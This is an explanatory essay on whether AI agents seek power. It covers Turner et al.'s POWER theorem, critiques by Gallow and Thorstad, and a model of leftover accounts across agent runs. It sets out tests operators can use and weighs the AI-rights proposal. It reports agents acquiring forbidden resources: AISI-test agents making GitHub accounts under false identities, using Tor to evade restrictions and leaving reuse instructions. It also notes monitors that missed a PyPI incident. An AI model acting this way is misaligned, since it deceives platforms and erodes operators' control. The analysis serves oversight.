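3. Agents with the goals we want will be much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use.
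4. Some of the flawed ones will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost power completely.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) quotes Carlsmith's reason for the fourth claim, which is that power helps with accomplishing objectives almost by definition. A leftover account can support at most the fourth claim, and only weakly, since a free mailbox gives an agent very little power over anyone.

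### Measuring power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put part of the argument into mathematics. They treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure how much of it an agent has in a given situation:

POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × E[*V*⋆(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

- *s* is the state, or situation, that the agent is in.
- *R* is a reward function, which stands for a goal. It gives every state a number, and *R*(*s*) is the number for the current state.
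- *γ* (gamma) is the discount rate, between 0 and 1. A reward one step later counts *γ* times as much, so an agent with a *γ* near 1 is patient.
- *V*⋆(*s*, *γ*) is the most reward, discounted and added up over time, that the agent could collect from state *s* if it acted perfectly for that goal.
- E is the average over many possible goals, weighted by how likely each one is.

The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in that state and can't change that. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1.

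Suppose that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its current state collects the same reward *R* at every step, for a discounted total of *R* / (1 − *γ*). Subtracting the first *R* and multiplying by (1 − *γ*) / *γ* gives *R*, so the agent's POWER is the average reward, 1/2. If the agent can settle in either of two states, it picks the one with the higher reward, which averages 2/3, so its POWER is 2/3. With three states to choose from it is 3/4, and with ten it is 10/11. Each further option adds less than the one before, so in this simple case a tenth account would be worth much less to an agent than a second.

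#### What the theorem assumes and proves

The main results concern what is best for "most" goals. Suppose an agent will end up permanently in one of three states: switched off, running in room A or running in room B. A goal gives these states the rewards 3, 2 and 1 in some order, so there are six possible goals. Being switched off has the highest reward in two of them, and one of the rooms does in the other four, so most of these goals make it best to stay on. Turner and colleagues apply this method of counting to any set of rewards by swapping which state gets which reward.

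"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which one it is in, and that it always acts in the best way for its goal. It also assumes a kind of symmetry, in which the futures open to the agent after one choice include a copy of those open after another. Under these conditions, the paper proves that the choice with more futures gives the agent at least as much POWER under most goals. If the states also connect in a certain way, that choice is at least as likely to be the best one. A patient agent will therefore tend to avoid shutdown if shutdown is a state it can't leave.

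They do not prove that agents will accumulate resources at other people's expense. They offer that as a conjecture.

They also prove that the best move doesn't always lead to more power. In one small environment, one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3. Yet with randomly drawn goals, the move towards less power is the best one two-thirds of the time. Likewise, an account that would be useful in many situations can be a waste of time for the current task.

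*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the theorem from perfect agents to many other ways of making decisions, including any that depend on the expected value of the outcomes. This answers much of the objection that the theorem is irrelevant to real agents because they don't act perfectly. The extended result still concerns what happens across most possible goals, which critics have focused on.

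### Objections and replies

Gallow argues that a resource can be useful to an agent and still not be worth acquiring, because of what the agent must give up to get it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many things, but Gallow isn't trying to become one because the money isn't worth the time it would take. Similarly, if an agent's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would only delay the delivery.

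Gallow tests the general thesis by imagining an intelligent agent with randomly chosen desires. In any single decision, such an agent is as likely to prefer one of two actions as the other, even if only one brings in resources. Over a series of decisions, however, it is more likely to make choices that allow more choices later. Suppose the agent is offered a different prize each day for ten days, and taking one ends the game. If it knows in advance what the prizes are and each is equally likely to be its favourite, it has a 90% chance of turning down the first one.

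This bias differs from a preference for staying safe, and can favour a dangerous option. In another of Gallow's examples, the agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, choose again. The bias favours roulette because more choices may follow. Similarly, an agent could lose a secure account because it preferred a risky option that could lead to more choices.

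A fair reply is that we should look for instrumental convergence across a series of decisions, since people save money for decisions they expect to make later. Tarsney models an agent working through a tree of decisions and finds that power helps with most final goals. But this finding has limited predictive value, because we often can't say which of an agent's options gives it more power unless we know something about its goals. A mailbox gives more power than a database to an agent that needs to register on websites, but less to one that needs to store records. Tarsney expects convergence to predict behaviour better if an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which no leftover account offers.

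Thorstad accepts that power is useful but disputes the later steps in the argument from usefulness to catastrophe. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An agent may also have several goals. To complete the argument, someone has to show that agents will seek power to an extreme degree and sacrifice almost everything else for it.

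Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about a particular agent by counting goals. Swapping the values that a decent person puts on helping an old lady across the street and robbing her would produce a robber, but it doesn't follow that the decent person only narrowly avoided becoming one. Turner and colleagues partly agree, since designers usually try to specify a good goal rather than pick one at random. But they reply that it may still be hard to specify one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

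The count of options also depends on how someone divides the environment into states. Thorstad replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep for ever. The mathematics then favours entering the network because it contains more states, though a sensible agent would see little difference between counting sheep and being off. Counting an agent's accounts can mislead in the same way, because ten keys that all open the same website give the agent only about one option.

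#### Saying the right thing and doing it

One of Thorstad's replies has become less convincing. Many examples of AI systems pursuing the wrong goal come from simple programs, and Thorstad argues that language models understand instructions too well to make such mistakes. To illustrate this, Thorstad told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked if it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

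What a model says it would do is weak evidence of what it does in the middle of a long task. In Järviniemi and colleagues' simulations, Mythos 5's answers about harm were often better than its conduct. Thorstad is right that understanding has improved, but this evidently doesn't guarantee restraint.

These objections mainly weaken the prediction of catastrophe. They don't refute the more modest claim that a capable agent with a hard task will often acquire things that help with it, sometimes without permission. Mythos 5, for example, looked for money to pay for a phone number. It stopped looking once it found a free mailbox, which fits Gallow's point about costs better than it fits an unlimited drive for resources.

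### If only the current session matters

Omohundro's robot cares about all the chess it could ever play, but an agent building a website may care only about finishing the website. In the formula, such an agent gives the same reward, say zero, to everything that happens after its session, so options that open up later add nothing to its POWER.

Turner and colleagues discuss the extreme case where *γ* is zero and the agent considers only its next step. If every state's reward comes from the same random distribution, a move towards a room with many exits is then no more likely to be best than a move towards a room with few. An agent in a session of several hours falls somewhere between this case and the patient chess robot. It may need a mailbox for the next hour, and it may have a reason to resist being stopped before it finishes, but it has no reason to mind if somebody closes the mailbox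 tomorrow.

An agent's goal can depend on what happens after the agent stops running. Suppose an operator tells an agent to keep a shop online until Christmas. Even if its process ends tonight, the agent has a reason to leave a working hosting account behind, because the shop will need hosting until Christmas.

#### A model of eleven runs

An illustrative calculation makes the difference clearer. Suppose agents do similar jobs one after another. Opening an account costs the first agent 40 steps, where a step is one action such as a command or a web request. The account saves 15 steps in any run that has it. The first run therefore loses:

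40 − 15 = 25 steps

Ten more runs follow, and each has a 50% chance of finding the account. Their expected saving is:

10 × 0.5 × 15 = 75 steps

| Whose steps count | Expected effect of opening the account |
|---|---|
| The first run | 25 steps lost |
| The ten later runs | 75 steps saved |
| All eleven runs | 50 steps saved |

An agent that cares only about its own session would do the job without the account, because opening it would lose 25 steps in that session and the agent gives no weight to savings in later runs. An agent that cared about all eleven runs would open the account.

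The gain depends on later agents being able to find the account. Across all eleven runs, opening it saves steps overall only if each later run has more than a one-in-six chance of finding it. If the operator's cleanup removed two-thirds of leftover accounts, that chance would fall from 50% to about 17% and the expected saving would drop to 25 steps, leaving no net gain. Cleanup therefore also weakens the incentive to open accounts.

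#### How training could favour leaving accounts

Training can produce this behaviour even if no agent cares about later runs, because it makes a model more likely to repeat whatever led to high scores. If a developer scores each run by its own steps, opening the account adds 25 steps to the first run, and training discourages it. If the developer scores all eleven runs together, perhaps to train agents that work as a team, opening the account saves 50 steps overall, and training can reinforce it. The model might then open accounts early in every job out of something like habit, without reasoning about later runs.

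In a mixed case, the developer scores each run separately but does not clear away what earlier runs left. Training then discourages agents from opening the account but rewards them for finding an existing one, which saves 15 steps. Agents could learn to search for leftover credentials without learning to leave any. A developer can prevent both habits by resetting the environment after every run, including anything the agents created on outside services.

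#### The same account, opened for an ordinary reason

If the first job were harder without an account, having one might save that run 60 steps instead of 15. The first agent would then save a net 20 steps by opening the account, and would open it for its own task. If the later jobs were unchanged, the ten later agents would still save an expected 75 steps in total.

An investigator who arrived afterwards would find the same account and the same later users in both versions, so the benefit to later agents is poor evidence of why the first agent opened the account. An experiment could provide better evidence by truthfully telling half of the agents that someone will close all their accounts when they finish. If those agents open as many accounts as the others, the benefit to later runs probably isn't why agents open them.

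A note left for other agents is stronger evidence of power-seeking than the account itself. Even a short note takes a step or two to write, and it usually doesn't help the current run unless other agents are working at the same time and could help in return.

### Six tests for a real case

An operator who finds an unexpected account usually has logs, a bill and a list of permissions. Six questions help the operator judge whether the account is a sign of power-seeking.

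A fair judgment of whether the agent needed the resource depends on what the agent knew at the time. A paid plan that looks wasteful now may have seemed reasonable to an agent that had just seen the free plan fail. The judgment also depends on whether a more limited resource, such as a key for one site, would have been enough.

*Was it allowed?* Permission may be explicit, or it may follow from the task, as when someone asks for a published website. It is harder to judge when the instructions don't address it. Anthropic reviewed four incidents and found that none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope. The prompts should have stated this, but a general request to solve a puzzle still isn't permission to break into a company's systems.

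If a key merely stays valid by default after the task ends, that is little evidence of power-seeking. It is much stronger evidence if the agent renews the key, copies it to a new place or objects to its removal.

*Did the agent hide the resource?* An agent may leave a resource out of its final summary through carelessness, but deleting a log entry or using a false name is harder to excuse. The agent's written reasoning is not enough to settle the question. Anthropic tested new monitors that read this reasoning and found that they would have missed the PyPI incident, because the model's statements led them to treat everything as simulated.

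If an agent writes instructions for the next session on how to use a key, that is stronger evidence of power-seeking than if it leaves the key in a folder the next session happens to read, because writing instructions takes extra effort.

Whether a person can still shut off the resource indicates the danger more than the agent's motive. An agent can create an account for a good reason and still leave nobody able to close it. The operator then has an urgent problem, even if everything else about the account is reassuring.

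Adding up the answers into a score would be a mistake. Acquiring a resource that was neither needed nor allowed clearly counts as power-seeking in the sense used here, even if the resource was small. If the resource was allowed but not needed, it is more often waste. If it was needed but forbidden, the agent has broken its instructions, and the operator should take that seriously. Signs that the agent hid the resource or passed it on suggest that the behaviour was not accidental.

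#### An authorised account and the AISI accounts

| Test | The pottery studio's hosting account | The GitHub accounts in AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Needed? | Yes, the website has to be hosted somewhere | Not for the intended solution, which lay inside the simulated network |
| Allowed? | Yes, the owner asked for a published site | No, though the instructions did not rule out deceiving people |
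| Kept after its use ended? | No, the site still uses it | Left in place when the runs ended; the agent had appealed against a suspension while still working |
| Hidden? | No, the owner's Stripe account lists it | From GitHub's users, through false identities and edited posts |
| Passed on? | Not by the agent | Yes, with instructions for reuse |
| Can a person end it? | Yes, the owner can close it | Yes, but AISI needed GitHub's help |

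The studio's account easily passes the tests. The same agent's API key does less well on the third, but the owner can revoke it in a minute.

The GitHub accounts fail the first two tests, so they meet the definition, at least in the runs where AISI's instructions were correct. In the runs where faulty instructions had ruled out every legitimate solution, the agent needed another way to complete the task, but it still didn't have permission to use one.

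AISI reports that the agent used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Using Tor and the false names deceived GitHub and its users. But AISI still had complete records of what the agent did, so the episode is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to escape its own operator.

Several agents were running at once, so one that cared only about its own session could have written the instructions for reuse in the hope of getting help, even though they look like preparation for the future. AISI concludes that the agent took all these actions to complete its assigned task. The case is therefore good evidence that an agent will acquire forbidden resources to complete an assigned task, but poor evidence that this agent valued the accounts for themselves or planned to use them after the test.

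### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models were involved in these incidents, each publish a document on how their models should behave. Both documents address power and resources.

OpenAI's Model Spec, in the versions it published in late 2025, bars its models from pursuing certain aims as ends in themselves, including self-preservation, evading shutdown, and accumulating computing power, data, credentials or other resources. A separate rule covers resources that an agent acquires as a means to something else. The agent must work within a scope agreed in advance, which sets the smaller goals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause, such as spending money, and a time by which it must stop unless someone approves further work.

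The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasises authorisation. Claude should not seek to gain or maintain power in unauthorised ways, or undermine people's ability to correct it or shut it down. Anthropic also hopes Claude will show restraint in using power and be willing to refuse power it shouldn't have.

OpenAI's text is easier to apply to a leftover key because it mentions credentials explicitly. Its ban on accumulating them as an end in itself would not have covered the search for a phone number in the PyPI case, since that search was only a means, but its rule on scope would have. Anthropic's wording covers both means and ends, but someone still has to decide whether an extra mailbox counts as power. Both companies revise these texts, so an investigator should use the version in force when the company trained the model.

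An operator cannot predict from either document how a model will behave. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the PyPI incident. A written rule is more useful for judging an agent's conduct afterwards than for predicting it.

### The case for letting AIs own things

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, take nearly the opposite approach in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They propose that the law let sufficiently capable AI systems hold property, make contracts and sue people who wrong them. Their main aim is to protect humans, and their argument does not require AIs to be conscious.

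Their reasoning comes from game theory. If a powerful AI has goals that differ from ours, people have a reason to switch it off or retrain it before it can act on them, and the AI has a reason to disempower people before they can do so. The two sides are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each does better by attacking first, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked.

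Trade could give both AIs and people something to lose from conflict. If an AI can sell its work, keep what it earns and rely on a court to enforce the deal, attacking would put its future income at risk. Suppose an attack would gain either side 50 units once, while peaceful trade brings each side 10 units a year. If both expect the trade to last more than five years, and neither heavily discounts the future, peace is worth more. The AI needs property rights as well as contract rights, because if it can't keep its earnings, it has no reason to value the next contract. Salib and Goldstein doubt that a bare promise to treat AIs kindly would have the same effect, since an AI would have little reason to believe it.

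#### The main objections

The proposal would give AI systems a legal way to acquire the resources that Omohundro and Carlsmith worry about. An AI that worked around the clock and had few expenses could become rich and use the money to buy computing power or pay people to act for it. The proposal would also change the last of the six tests, because an operator can close its own account but might need a court order to close one that belonged to the AI.

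Another difficulty is that the peace lasts only while trade is worth more than conquest, and a far more capable AI might find that humans had little to sell it. Salib and Goldstein answer that, because of comparative advantage, both sides can gain when each concentrates on what it does relatively well, even if one is better at everything. This holds for parties who respect each other's property, but it doesn't show that an AI would rather buy the land and energy that people use than take them.

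Lawmakers would also have to decide who the owner is. It could be the model, one running copy of it, or a continuing program with its own wallet, such as Automaton. If a copy signed a contract and then stopped, someone would have to decide whether the next copy owed the debt. Companies might also put risky work in the name of an AI with few assets, so that people it harmed would have nothing to collect. Lawmakers could require insurance or a minimum amount of capital, as they already do for some businesses.

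The most basic problem for today's agents, as in the eleven-run model, is that the promise of future income can restrain only an agent that cares about the future. An agent that cares only about its current session would gain nothing from next year's contracts, so owning property would give it no new reason to behave well, and closing its accounts when it finishes would take away nothing it values.
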